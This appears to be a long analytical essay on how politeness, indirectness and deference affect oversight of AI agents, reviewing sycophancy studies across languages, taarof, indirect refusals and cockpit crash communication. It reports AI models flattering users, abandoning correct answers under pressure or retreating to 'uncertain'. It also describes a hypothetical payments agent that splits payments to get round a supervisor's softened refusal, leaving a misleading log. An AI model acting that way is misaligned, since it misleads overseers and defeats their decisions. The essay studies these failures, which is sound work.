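The test of moral sycophancy is meant to work without a baseline. The researchers took 1,591 conflicts in which Reddit readers had sided with the writer, and had GPT-4o retell each from the other party's point of view. They reasoned that nobody should clear both parties of blame, whatever their norms. The models did so in 48 per cent of cases on average, ranging from 15 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68 per cent for Llama 3 8B. This is better evidence of flattery than the comparison with human answers, because it doesn't depend on how much reassurance is normal. It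 isn't conclusive, since a fair judge who hears only one account at a time might believe each of them.

The same test on 858 breaches of etiquette from 75 countries gave a very different ranking. DeepSeek-V3's rate fell from 65 per cent to 11, while Gemini's rose from 15 to 49. But these prompts contained questions such as "Am I being reasonable?" A visitor who didn't know a custom and a host who took offence can both be reasonable, so some of the double approvals may be correct.

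Oversight offers a way around the problem, because the reader either understands a correction or doesn't. The supervisor needs to learn that switching off the check caused the fault. The same threshold for understanding can apply everywhere, even if some readers need a blunt sentence and others would understand a hint. Politeness need not make a correction less clear. In the human-written advice, Cheng and colleagues found only weak correlations between politeness and validation (0.27), indirectness (0.25) or framing (−0.25). But applying such a threshold requires measuring what readers understand, which ELEPHANT doesn't do.

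### Corrections in five languages

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) covers how models word their corrections and how those corrections affect readers. The researchers turned exam questions into 2,685 false and 895 true statements, divided equally among English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. In one prompt, the user asked whether a statement was true. In the others, the user assumed it was true and asked for information about it, either as a student who wanted search terms or study resources or as a professor who wanted academic papers. Some of these prompts also credited the statement to a source, such as a textbook, a friend or the professor's own research.

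Seven models answered: GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Small 4, Gemma 4 E4B, Aya Expanse 32B and two sizes of Qwen 3.5. The researchers classified individual phrases instead of giving each response a single label.

| Phrase type | English example |
|---|---|
| Explicit refutation | "is false" |
| Indirect pushback | "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification" |
| Praise | "excellent and insightful" |
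| Confirmation | "validates your finding" |

Gemini 3.5 Flash did the labelling, and the researchers checked its labels against the judgments of two native speakers per language. The model was least reliable at recognising indirect pushback, so the figures for that category are the least certain.

The models pushed back in 65.3 per cent of their responses to the students and professors. A conventional test would count all of these as successes, but typically fewer than half contained an explicit refutation. Across all responses to these users, 29.4 per cent mixed pushback with praise or confirmation, usually with the affirmation first. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in 60.1 per cent of its responses to them.

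Authority had the effect Brown and Levinson's *P* predicts. Professors tended to get fewer explicit refutations than students, and models challenged a textbook's claim less often than a friend's. Some of this could be sensible, since textbooks are usually more reliable than friends. But the models challenged false statements more often when asked directly whether the statements were true, so the models often had the knowledge to correct a user and didn't use it.

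Corrections were more indirect in Hindi and Yoruba than in the other languages. In Hindi, Yoruba and Chinese, most of the responses that pushed back did so only indirectly. The researchers note that this fits the usual description of these languages as belonging to high-context cultures. But five of the seven models praised users most in Hindi, although sociolinguists describe compliments as common in American English and more restricted in South and East Asia. If the models had simply picked up the norms of Hindi speakers, they should have been more sparing with praise as well as more indirect.

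Other causes are possible. Except for Mistral's, the reasoning visible to the researchers was more than 98 per cent English, whatever the language of the answer. Models also tend to be less reliable on facts in Hindi and Yoruba, so some of the indirect wording may reflect uncertainty rather than tact. The Hindi statements were new machine translations, because the team's Hindi speakers found the original Hindi versions ungrammatical.

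### What readers believed afterwards

The researchers then recruited 300 crowdworkers, 100 each for English, German and Chinese. They left out Hindi and Yoruba because the models' responses in those languages didn't consistently sound natural. Each participant read five responses of a single type, all to false statements, and rated how accurate each statement was before and after reading the response. To hide the purpose of the study, the researchers asked participants to pick the best search terms.

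For English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably moved beliefs towards the truth. The table shows how often participants rated the false statement inaccurate after reading the response.

| Response type | English speakers | German speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect pushback only | 28.7% | 28.6% |
| Explicit refutation | 46.7% | 43.8% |

Even explicit refutation failed more often than it worked. The models' responses to such requests averaged 46.7 lines, and only two or three of those lines contained any pushback. The participants were also looking for something else, as a supervisor may skim a long report to find out whether the release is ready. The position of a correction and the amount of text around it may therefore matter as much as its wording.

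Among Chinese speakers, the only type of response that significantly corrected beliefs was affirmation followed by indirect pushback. It is tempting to explain this by face, but the three groups differed in several other ways:

- The Chinese speakers had more education on average than the German or English speakers.
- Each group read different statements and different responses. The Chinese set included history and psychology, for example, while the English set included medicine and physics.
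- Everyone read the instructions in English.
- The English speakers all lived in the United States, while the German and Chinese speakers could live anywhere.

The samples were also small, with about 25 people per response type in each language. If none of the four types had any effect, and the tests were independent, at least one test would still be significant at the 5 per cent level about 19 per cent of the time. A significant result for one type and an insignificant result for another also don't show that the first works better, because that would take a direct comparison. This evidence is too weak to justify adding praise to reports for Chinese-speaking overseers.

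### Adding "Wait a minute"

The two Qwen models pushed back almost as often when users took a statement for granted as when they asked about it. They also wrote "wait" in over 95 per cent of their reasoning traces, compared with 2.7 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers therefore tried a technique from earlier work by Myra Cheng, Robert Hawkins and Dan Jurafsky, which starts the model's answer with "Wait a minute" and lets the model continue. They tested 500 requests per model and language, once with the English phrase and once with a translation.

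Both versions could increase pushback against false statements. In English, some models reached their rate when asked directly whether a statement was true. Praise and indirect wording became less common but didn't always disappear. Some of the gains came with objections to true statements, though *Pushback in a Haystack* gives no overall figure for these.

False positives would matter more at work than in this experiment, because the dataset contains three false statements for every true one, whereas most of a supervisor's instructions are presumably sound. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 instructions contain an error, and that the phrase raises the share of these that the agent challenges from 60 to 90 per cent, but also raises the share of sound instructions it challenges from 2 to 10 per cent. The agent would catch 45 errors instead of 30, but its mistaken objections would rise from 19 to 95,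 or about two-thirds of all its objections.

### Is sycophancy worse outside English?

Studies that compare languages give conflicting answers, partly because they measure different things. In the largest, *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested six models in 38 languages. They gave each model a prompt and two ready-made replies, one agreeing with the user and one declining or disagreeing, and calculated which reply the model was more likely to give. All six models favoured agreement more often in languages almost absent from their instruction training, such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese, than in well-resourced ones. The difference ranged from 11.1 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to 36.4 for Sarvam-M, a model specialised in Indian languages.

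Guessing alone would push a model's rate towards 50 per cent in a language it barely understands. That can't be the whole explanation, since several models exceeded 70 per cent in these languages on topics such as illegal activities. But the test never has a model write its own answer, so an oddly translated refusal could also score lower than the alternative because it is improbable text. A lack of training data is the most plausible cause of the pattern. Sarvam-M was no more sycophantic in the less-resourced languages it was built for than in the well-resourced ones, which would be hard to explain if speakers' manners caused the pattern.

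There is no such pattern among major languages. Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, had three models answer 100 questions from each of two datasets in six languages, then challenged the answers without suggesting alternatives. They separated cases where a model gave up a correct answer from cases where it had been wrong to begin with. Llama 3.1 8B started with a wrong answer and then changed it in over 40 per cent of trials, which reflects its knowledge more than its willingness to please.

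In *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026) counted how often three older models agreed with 353 opinions on climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism. The first three rows of the table give the share of correct answers that a model abandoned on TruthfulQA, one of the two datasets. The last three rows give the share of opinions that a model agreed with, so they are not comparable with the first three.

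| Study | Model | English | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokharel and Agrawal | Qwen 2.5 7B | 64% | Japanese, 10% | English, 64% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | Spanish, 46% | Russian, 53% |
| | GPT-5.4 mini | 26% | Russian, 16% | English, 26% |
| Aldahlawi and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 3% | English, 3% | Arabic, 21% |
| | GPT-4o mini | 18% | Portuguese, 10% | Arabic, 45% |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 11% | Portuguese, 2% | French, 43% |

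Qwen yielded to pressure most in English, its most accurate language, and least in Japanese, the opposite of what we would expect if it had learned the deference often attributed to Japanese speakers. GPT-5.4 mini abandoned 39 per cent of its correct answers on TruthfulQA when the user flatly told it that it was wrong and should reconsider, but no more than 17 per cent under any other kind of pressure. Overseers who contradict a model this bluntly may be causing it to abandon a correct report.

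The figures for opinions are weaker evidence of sycophancy. The prompts attributed each opinion to a friend of the user and asked for the model's own stance, so a model that agreed may have been giving its usual view in that language. Retelling each case from the opposite side, as in ELEPHANT, would have distinguished this from sycophancy.

A model can also avoid contradicting someone without agreeing with them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, asked three Chinese models 12,165 yes-or-no questions in Chinese, with "uncertain" as a third option. When the user stated a false belief, DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning changed 12.1 per cent of its correct answers to wrong ones and 18.4 per cent to "uncertain". The researchers suggest that the shift to "uncertain" is consistent with saving the user's face, but they do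 not claim that the models intend it. They made no comparison with English, so the shift may be just as common in other languages. Either way, the overseer is told that the model is uncertain about a question it had answered correctly.

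## Indirect instructions and the norms a model learns in training

Overseers soften their messages too, and then the model has to work out what they mean. Suppose the payments agent has found 340 customers who never received their refunds, and asks its supervisor, "Shall I pay these now?" She replies, "That may be a little difficult." She means no, and everyone in the office where she learned the job would have understood that. The accounts team is closing the month's books, and nobody may move money until Monday.

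The agent first has to recognise that the sentence, unlike silence, is an answer. An agent that reads it literally, as a description of the task, may look for whatever makes the payments difficult and work around it, for instance by splitting them into smaller batches. It would then be working to defeat a refusal. The agent also has to see that "may" and "a little" soften the refusal and don't mean that the supervisor is undecided. Finally, it has to work out how far the refusal extends. She has ruled out paying now, but hasn't said whether the agent may prepare the payments for Monday.

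If the agent goes ahead, it will misspend the money and leave a misleading log. The log will contain a request, a reply without the word "no", and a payment, so anyone who audits it later may conclude that the supervisor agreed.

The agent can also ask her what she meant. Let *p* be the probability that the reply means no, *L* the loss from paying against her wishes, and *c* the cost of asking. Paying loses *p* × *L* on average, so it is better than asking only if *p* is below *c*/*L*. If a wrongful payment run costs €5,000 to correct and the delay from asking costs €50, the limit is 1 per cent, and an agent that is 95 per cent sure it has permission should still ask. But it will ask only if it notices that the reply is ambiguous. Asking is also socially awkward, because the supervisor chose her words to avoid a flat refusal and now has to give one.

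### Indirect refusals in Japanese, Korean and Chinese

The closest test to this case comes from Japanese finance. For *Ebisu*, Peng, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 94 questions that investors asked four large Japanese companies, and the companies' answers. Two Japanese finance experts graded each answer on a five-point scale, from +2 for a strong commitment to −2 for a strong refusal, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. The researchers then asked 22 models to grade the same answers.

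Meta's Llama 4 Scout did best, matching the experts on 57 of the 94 answers (61 per cent). GPT-5 matched them on 52 (55 per cent), Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 49 (52 per cent) and Gemini 3 Flash on 37 (39 per cent). With only 94 answers, the margin of error around 55 per cent is about 10 points either way, so the order of the first three could be due to chance. GPT-4o matched the experts on only three answers. Random guessing would have matched about 19, so GPT-4o probably had trouble with the scale or the answer format as well as with Japanese.

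The study has no human score to compare these with. The two experts agreed closely, but they worked from detailed guidelines, so their agreement doesn't show how well an ordinary Japanese manager would do. The scoring also treats all errors alike. Grading a strong refusal as a weak one lowers a model's score as much as grading it as a commitment, although only the second error would lead an agent to act without permission.

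Peng and colleagues found some evidence of that second error. Models trained mainly on English graded the answers as showing more commitment than Japanese-adapted models of the same size did, but the finding rests on only two pairs of models. In one pair, Llama 3.3 70B gave an average grade of 0.98 and its Japanese adaptation gave 0.84, but the adaptation matched the experts on only three more answers. In the other pair, both models were wrong more than 90 per cent of the time.

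Models make the agent's mistake in Korean as well. *Read the Room, Read the Image*, a 2026 study that pairs remarks with pictures, found that models often took indirect requests for plain remarks in Korean, but rarely did so in English. The study attributes the Korean errors partly to gaps in the models' knowledge of food culture, collectivist norms and differences between generations. Even HyperCLOVA, a model specialised in Korean, rarely recovered the intended request. For Chinese, *You Really Didn't Get That?* (2026) offers 4,735 test items based on indirect and playful social media comments, and reports that current models still struggle to recover the writers' intentions. Jokes on social media differ from a supervisor's refusal, but the meaning of both depends on what came before.

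Some tests reward a model for being indirect itself. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a Japanese test in which the model has to complete a refusal, and direct refusals count as wrong because they are socially inappropriate. An agent trained to pass such a test might decline an unsafe instruction so indirectly that its overseer misses the refusal.

None of the models named in the Japanese finance results dates from 2026. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a little evidence on newer systems. Li and colleagues rewrote messages between AI agents playing Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, and used GPT Luna 5.6 to check the rewrites. When they turned 13 statements into hints, their two human readers both judged the meaning intact in only one case, although one reader was much stricter than the other.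 On a separate set of comments about people's performances, the study's AI judge recognised all 31 blunt comments but only 1 of 14 indirect ones. Li and colleagues attribute this to the labelling, because the annotators knew what the speaker really thought and so could tell when "It was interesting" was a criticism. An agent often lacks such knowledge, and it can infer little from "a little difficult" unless it knows that the accounts team is closing the books.

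### Taarof

Researchers have tested ritual politeness more thoroughly in Persian. Taarof is a system of etiquette in which people make offers they don't expect others to accept and decline things they want. For example, an Iranian taxi driver may say "Be my guest this time" at the end of a ride. The passenger should insist on paying, and one who thanks the driver and leaves has mistaken a ritual offer for a real one.

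For *We Politely Insist*, Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) created 450 role-play scenes in English, based on academic and cultural descriptions of taarof. Five native speakers reviewed the scenes. Etiquette calls for taarof in 70 per cent of them. In the others it would be out of place, as when a chief executive turns down a traditional tea that an employee has brought for everyone. GPT-4 judged whether each reply fitted the expected behaviour, and its judgements matched human labels on 94 per cent of a sample of 50. Three groups of 11 people answered 30 of the scenes.

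| | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 trained further on Persian text. They did about as well as people with no Iranian background. Polite replies often failed to follow the etiquette. An automatic classifier rated 84.5 per cent of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7 per cent did what the etiquette required.

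Translating the scenes into Persian raised every model's score where taarof was expected. The gains ranged from 11 points for Dorna to 33 for GPT-4o, and DeepSeek V3 reached 68.6 per cent. The models had evidently learned more of the etiquette than they showed in English. An Iranian supervisor who writes to an agent in English, as many employees of international firms would, may therefore get worse performance than one who writes in Persian.

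For oversight, these scores have two drawbacks. Only about a quarter of the scenes test whether a model recognises someone else's taarof, while the rest test whether it can start or return the ritual. A model that has learned taarof has also learned that a refusal may not be final. In one scene, the guest is supposed to accept chocolate after declining it several times, because the host says, "I won't take no for an answer." One non-Iranian participant wrote, "Excuse me? I said no!" An agent that takes an overseer's real refusal for a ritual one could send 340 payments, whereas the opposite mistake loses some time. All five models date from 2024, and nobody appears to have published taarof scores for models released in 2026.

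### Polite and rude prompts

An overseer's tone could also affect how well a model carries out an instruction it has understood. Mehta, Saxena and colleagues tested this in *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) with PLUM, a collection of 500 prompts in each of English, Hindi and Spanish, divided equally among five tones. They gave the prompts to five models after a polite conversation, after a rude one, and with no prior conversation, which produced 22,500 answers. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by averaging eight automatic measures, such as coherence, grammar and readability. The table gives the mean of the five models' published scores.

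| Tone of the prompt | English | Hindi | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly ("Could you please help me understand…") | 0.595 | 0.511 | 0.503 |
| Deferential ("I am sorry to bother you, but…") | 0.598 | 0.547 | 0.522 |
| Challenging ("Seriously? You don't already know…") | 0.599 | 0.517 | 0.589 |
| Condescending ("You probably do not even understand…") | 0.609 | 0.503 | 0.552 |
| Plain command ("Explain…") | 0.628 | 0.530 | 0.544 |

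Mehta and colleagues report that polite prompts improve answers by up to 11 per cent. The closest match in their results is for Llama 3 in English, which scored 0.639 after a polite conversation and 0.578 after a rude one. That comparison varies the tone of the earlier conversation, not of the prompt itself. On average, English prompts worked best as plain commands and worst as friendly requests.

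The researchers link the Hindi and Spanish results to the norms of those languages. All five models did best with the challenging tone in Spanish, but only two did best with the deferential tone in Hindi, where Llama 3's unusually high score raises the average. None of the eight metrics measures whether an answer is correct, and the readability formula was designed for English. Every prompt, whatever its tone, also asked for an explanation, so the models never had to decide whether they had permission to do something. The study is therefore not a good reason for overseers to soften their orders.

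### Where a model's norms come from

A model's training text can shape its norms, as can raters and developers' guidelines. If the text in each language reflects different norms, the model may behave differently when the prompt language changes.

Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) tested this in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* by giving OpenAI's GPT and Baidu's ERNIE the same psychological measures in English and Chinese. They used GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5 and ran each measure 100 times per language, according to *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026). In Chinese, the models put more weight on the group and attributed people's behaviour more to circumstances than to personality. They were also more likely to say the answer depended on the situation, or to give a range instead of a single number.

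The difference extended to advice. In a test described in MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*, GPT favoured an insurance slogan about the customer's family when prompted in Chinese and one about the customer's own peace of mind when prompted in English. Telling the models in English to answer as an average person born and living in China made their answers resemble the Chinese ones.

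In *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, Sun and Wang (2025) dispute how general this is. They object that the original tasks had only 4 to 12 questions each, a weakness that repeating the same questions 100 times doesn't remove. They ran four similar experiments with 30 to 60 items each on eight newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and found almost no overall effect of language.

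Sun and Wang wrote new test items because Lu and colleagues had not released theirs, and they also made the models justify their answers, so this wasn't an exact replication. In one experiment, they told the models to respond as an average Chinese person in both languages. Going by Lu and colleagues' results, that instruction would remove much of the difference the experiment was meant to detect. *Nature Human Behaviour*, which published the original study, declined the reply, saying it didn't fundamentally challenge the conclusions. It remains uncertain whether the shift in values occurs in models after GPT-4.

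Manners seem to follow the prompt language more reliably. Persian prompts brought out more taarof in all five models. Newer models show a similar effect in Japanese. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all drafted more indirect and apologetic workplace emails when prompted in Japanese than in English. One plausible reason is that courtesy consists largely of set phrases, which a model can learn directly from text, whereas no particular wording corresponds to a rating on a scale of collectivism.

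The training text in each language also affects the content of a model's answers. A study in *Nature*, reported by Osmonbekov (2026), found evidence that Chinese state-controlled media enter training data and can influence what models say about China. GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. These findings concern political answers and are not direct evidence of how a model interprets a refusal.

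Raters can change a model's norms after it has learned from text. In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) asked native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese to rate nine models' answers to 3,490 questions about culture. The researchers paired the best- and worst-rated answers to each training question and trained four small models to prefer the better one. The table shows the models' scores out of 10 on social norms before and after training, based on 30 test questions per language.

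| Model | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.55 → 7.90 | 6.33 → 6.93 | 5.67 → 5.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.62 → 5.36 | 2.87 → 3.70 | 2.47 → 2.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.48 → 7.66 | 5.44 → 5.55 | 4.13 → 4.30 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.93 → 4.53 | 2.03 → 2.46 | 2.40 → 2.43 |

Every score rose, but none by more than 0.83 points. Guo and colleagues conclude that models that start out weak hardly improve. Mistral's averages across all question types fit this conclusion, but Llama also started low and gained the most. The ratings came mainly from two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese annotators. They agreed well with the extra annotators who checked a sample, but two people are a small sample from which to judge the norms of the Arab world.

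Training on a single convention achieved more. Gohari Sadr and colleagues trained Llama 3 on 532 examples, which raised its score on unseen scenes that call for taarof from 37.2 to 79.5 per cent, close to the level of native speakers. Putting 12 worked examples in the prompt, without training, raised the score to 57.6 per cent. GPT-4 wrote some of the training examples and judged the results, so the gains may partly reflect GPT-4's version of taarof. A developer could probably use the same method to teach a model that "a little difficult" can mean no, but might have to repeat the training for each convention.

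### AI drafts of an overseer's email

Models' norms can also reach overseers through AI writing tools. In the email experiment, Sakai and colleagues asked 86 Japanese and 89 American full-time employees to write three messages to a boss in their own language. The messages asked for a favour, disagreed with a decision or refused a task. Participants wrote the first message without AI. For each of the other two, they could click a button to get a ready-made draft that they could edit. One draft was in a low-context style and the other in a high-context style. The researchers then counted markers of indirectness and softening, such as apologies and polite request forms, per 100 words.

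Without AI, the Japanese participants used more of these markers than the Americans. Their emails lost an average of 3.7 markers per 100 words with the low-context draft and changed by 0.2 with the high-context draft. The Americans' emails gained 4.9 markers with the high-context draft and changed by 0.5 with the low-context one. One American who wrote without AI told the boss that "we need to stick to our basics and revert changes". Another, who used the high-context draft, asked "would it be possible to reconsider the timing and procedure of the change".

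Sakai and colleagues stress that the drafts had the most influence when they clashed with the writer's culture. But in every condition, 87 to 95 per cent of the words in the final emails came from the draft. People who keep nearly all of a draft also keep its style, so their emails will change most when that style is furthest from their own.

The effect is probably smaller in everyday use, because the researchers chose the drafts with the greatest contrast in style and analysed only people who had generated both drafts. The second restriction excluded 36 per cent of the Americans, some of whom said they preferred to write in their own words, but only 3 per cent of the Japanese. No boss read the emails, so the experiment doesn't show whether the new wording would lead to misunderstandings.

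It could do so in oversight, where readers learn over time what a colleague's hedges mean. In the earlier example, a hedge from Speaker A meant a 40 per cent chance of a problem. Suppose A starts accepting AI drafts that hedge in 80 per cent of the problem reports and 60 per cent of the others. If one report in ten still concerns a problem, a hedge now means a chance of 8/62, or about 13 per cent. A reader who doesn't know about the drafts will investigate too often at first, and may then stop taking A's hedges seriously.

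A shared drafting tool could also make reports easier to interpret if it hedged only when the writer was in doubt. But overseers may also use it to write to an agent, and if it turns "no, wait until Monday" into "that may be a little difficult", the agent has to infer a refusal that its supervisor had stated plainly.

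## Deference to superiors and to machines

In the examples so far, an overseer had an objection and the difficulty was in communicating it. Overseers can also give up an objection. Suppose the second supervisor still thinks the refund module is unsafe, but the agent now reports that every test has passed, and the head of payments wants the release out by nine. He may approve the release because he concludes that the agent knows the code better than he does, or that the head of payments must have good reasons. Either way he has deferred, meaning he has yielded his own judgment to a system or person he regards as having authority.

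### Deference, trust, reliance and obedience

Trust, reliance and obedience often accompany deference, but each can occur without it. Trust is an attitude, and *The Effect of Culture on Trust in Automation*, by Chien, Lewis and colleagues, uses a common definition of it as the expectation that an automated system will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could come to harm. A supervisor who trusts the agent may still check its logs because the firm requires it.

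Reliance means acting on the agent's output. A supervisor who has formed no opinion of the module can rely on the agent without giving up any judgment. Obedience means doing what one is told. A supervisor who tells the head of payments in writing that the release is unsafe, then releases it when the head orders it, has obeyed without deferring. The objection stays on record for anyone who audits the decision.

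To observe deference, a researcher has to know what people thought before they heard from the authority. An overseer who approves a faulty release after reading an AI agent's mistaken report may have suppressed a doubt, or may have made the same mistake as the agent. A researcher who records only the final decision can't tell which happened.

### Mitigated speech in the cockpit

Much of the evidence on deference to superiors comes from aviation, because cockpit recordings preserve what junior crew members said before an accident. In January 1982, an Air Florida Boeing 737 waited in the snow at Washington for 45 minutes after de-icing. The first officer pointed out icicles on another aircraft, remarked that de-icing gives "a false feeling of security", and suggested checking the wings again. The captain replied that they would be leaving in a minute. During the take-off run, a frozen sensor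 made engine power look higher than it was. The first officer said, "That's not right." The captain said it was. The first officer answered, "Naw, I don't think that's right," and seven seconds later, "Ah, maybe it is." The aircraft crashed into the Potomac River. Fischer uses this exchange in *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse* to show how a first officer can see a danger and still fail to get the captain to act on it.

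Linguists call such wording mitigated speech. Goguen, Linde and Murphy (1986), in *Crew Communications as a Factor in Aviation Accidents*, measured it on a four-step scale:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Aggravated | "Listen, close that damn window right now." |
| Direct | "Close the window." |
| Low mitigation | "Would you close the window?" |
| High mitigation | "Please, would you mind closing the window?" |

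The scale doesn't separate hedges, softeners and indirect requests, since all three make an utterance less forceful. Goguen and colleagues applied it to 1,725 English utterances from recordings of eight accidents involving US airlines. Six airline professionals who rated a sample of 31 utterances agreed with the researchers 80 per cent of the time on average.

Crew members softened their requests to superiors more than their requests to subordinates. They spoke more plainly once the whole crew had recognised a problem. The others were less likely to take up a new topic when the speaker raised it in softened language. Among 62 proposals for action, those the captain didn't approve were more softened on average than those he approved.

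The difference between ranks was modest, at about a fifth of a step on the scale. This estimate is calculated from the statistics for six of the recordings and assumes similar numbers of requests in each direction. Softening also may not have caused the proposals to fail, because people soften proposals they are unsure of, and a captain may reject such a proposal because it is weak. Every recorded flight ended in an accident, so the study can't show how often captains on ordinary flights understand a hint and act on it.

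### Captains' commands and first officers' hints

Fischer and her NASA colleague Judith Orasanu got around some of these problems by giving every pilot the same situations. They asked 69 captains and 88 first officers from three US airlines to read eight short incidents and write down what they would say to the colleague flying the aircraft. In one incident, the weather radar shows heavy rain 25 miles ahead and the other pilot keeps to his course. Captains read a version in which the first officer was flying, and first officers read the reverse. The researchers sorted the requests into six forms, from the most direct to the least:

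| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Command | "Turn 30° right." |
| Crew obligation | "I think we need to deviate right about now." |
| Crew suggestion | "Let's go around the weather." |
| Query | "Which direction would you like to deviate?" |
| Preference | "I think it would be wise to turn left or right." |
| Hint | "That return at 25 miles looks mean." |

Captains used commands three times as often as first officers did, and first officers used hints three times as often as captains. Both were more direct when the risk was high. Commands rose from 47 to 63 per cent of captains' requests. Among first officers, the three most direct forms together rose from 24 to 47 per cent, but hints remained the most common single form.

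Brown and Levinson's theory also predicts that people hint more when a mistake is more embarrassing for the person who made it. Pilots didn't do this consistently. American first officers were more direct about a captain's serious errors than about his minor ones when the risk was low, and hinted more about the embarrassing errors when the risk was high. A serious error embarrasses the captain, which encourages hinting, but it also makes a correction more urgent, which encourages directness.

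Fischer and Orasanu repeated the study with 376 pilots from three European countries, in the pilots' own languages. European captains hinted more than American captains, and European first officers gave more commands than American first officers, so the gap between the ranks was narrower in Europe. Fischer and Orasanu had expected a wider one, because earlier surveys had found less power distance in American crews than in European ones. One possible reason for the mismatch is that the surveys measured whether pilots think juniors should question a captain, not how juniors would do it. A first officer can firmly believe in speaking up and then do it with a hint about the radar. A questionnaire score for power distance is therefore a poor guide to how people word a warning, at least among these pilots.

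In a further study, 63 American pilots imagined that they had made the errors themselves and rated possible responses from a colleague of the other rank. Both ranks preferred "we need to" statements to commands, even in dangerous situations, and gave higher ratings to requests that came with a reason. Captains also rated hints from first officers as effective, but they had just read a description of the incident, so they knew what each hint referred to. To get the top rating, a response also had to keep relations in the crew good. These ratings therefore can't show whether a hint would alert a captain who has missed the problem.

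### Avianca 52 and Korean Air 801

According to a well-known claim, national culture helped cause some plane crashes. Robert Helmreich argued in *Anatomy of a System Accident* (1994) that culture contributed to the loss of Avianca Flight 52, and Malcolm Gladwell popularised the idea in *Outliers* (2008), also applying it to Korean Air Flight 801. On this account, junior crew members from societies with high power distance soften their warnings or keep quiet, so their superiors' mistakes go uncorrected.

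Avianca 52 was flying from Bogotá to New York on 25 January 1990. After long delays in bad weather and a failed attempt to land, the crew told the control tower "we're running out of fuel", according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1990). When a controller asked whether they had enough fuel, a pilot replied "I guess so, thank you very much", as quoted in Aviation English's *Avianca Flight 052*. The aircraft crashed on Long Island about ten minutes after the first of these messages. The board's *Safety Recommendation* (1991) reports that 73 of the 158 people aboard died. One controller testified that nothing the crew said had specifically indicated a real problem, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jet Crash Hearings Focus on a Failure to Communicate* (1990).

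In the cockpit researchers' terms, "we're running out of fuel" is a hint, because it reports a problem without asking for anything. On the cockpit recording, the captain told the first officer in Spanish to declare an emergency, and the first officer assured him that he had, although he never used the word on the radio. Simple deference to a superior doesn't explain this, since a deferential first officer would have declared the emergency. The first officer may have been reluctant to make demands of the New York controllers, or he may have believed that "running out of fuel", together with an earlier request for "priority", meant the same thing in English as "emergency".

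The NTSB attributed the crash to the crew's poor fuel management and failure to communicate the emergency. It listed as contributing factors the crew's failure to use an airline dispatch service during the flight, poor traffic management by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the lack of standard terms for low fuel. Board member Christopher Hart disagreed about the terms. In a statement reproduced in US Deadly Events' *1990 — Jan 25, Avianca #52 runs out of fuel and crashes*, he argued that "Mayday" and "Emergency" already existed and the pilots had failed to use them. The FAA's *NTSB Recommendations* shows that the board nevertheless recommended a shared glossary of fuel terms. The board's statement of causes doesn't mention national culture.

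Korean Air Flight 801 is a better candidate for a crash in which deference played a part. The Boeing 747 flew into a hill on Guam at night in August 1997, killing 228 of the 254 people aboard. The first officer called for the captain to abandon the approach only seconds before impact. In its 2000 accident report, the NTSB blamed the captain for briefing and flying the approach poorly, and the first officer and flight engineer for failing to monitor and cross-check him. But it also cited the captain's fatigue, Korean Air's inadequate training, and the FAA's deliberate restriction of a ground-based altitude warning system.

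Gladwell interpreted some of the crew's remarks about the weather as veiled warnings, including the flight engineer's comment that the radar had helped them a lot. *Culturalism, Gladwell, and Airplane Crashes* (2013), a post on the blog *Ask a Korean!*, replied that he had quoted the conversation selectively. The flight engineer was 57 and the captain was 42. Age as well as rank confers standing in Korea, so it is not obvious which of them should have deferred to the other.

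American crews have made the same mistakes. In 1978, a United Airlines captain preoccupied with a landing-gear problem near Portland, Oregon, asked for a calculation based on another 15 minutes in the air. The flight engineer answered, "Fifteen minutes is gonna really run us low on fuel here," in one of the recordings that Goguen and colleagues analysed. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed less than half an hour later. Fischer and Orasanu cite an NTSB review of 37 major accidents involving US airline crews between 1978 and 1990. The review found failures to monitor or challenge a colleague in three-quarters of them.

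Hofstede's scores don't single out the two crews either. He gave Colombia 67 for power distance and South Korea 60, compared with 40 for the United States, but France scored 68. By these scores alone, French first officers should be at least as deferential as Korean ones. Korean Air's record also points to the airline's practices. It reformed its training around 2000 and had no fatal crash in the next two decades, although Korean norms about rank and age presumably changed much less.

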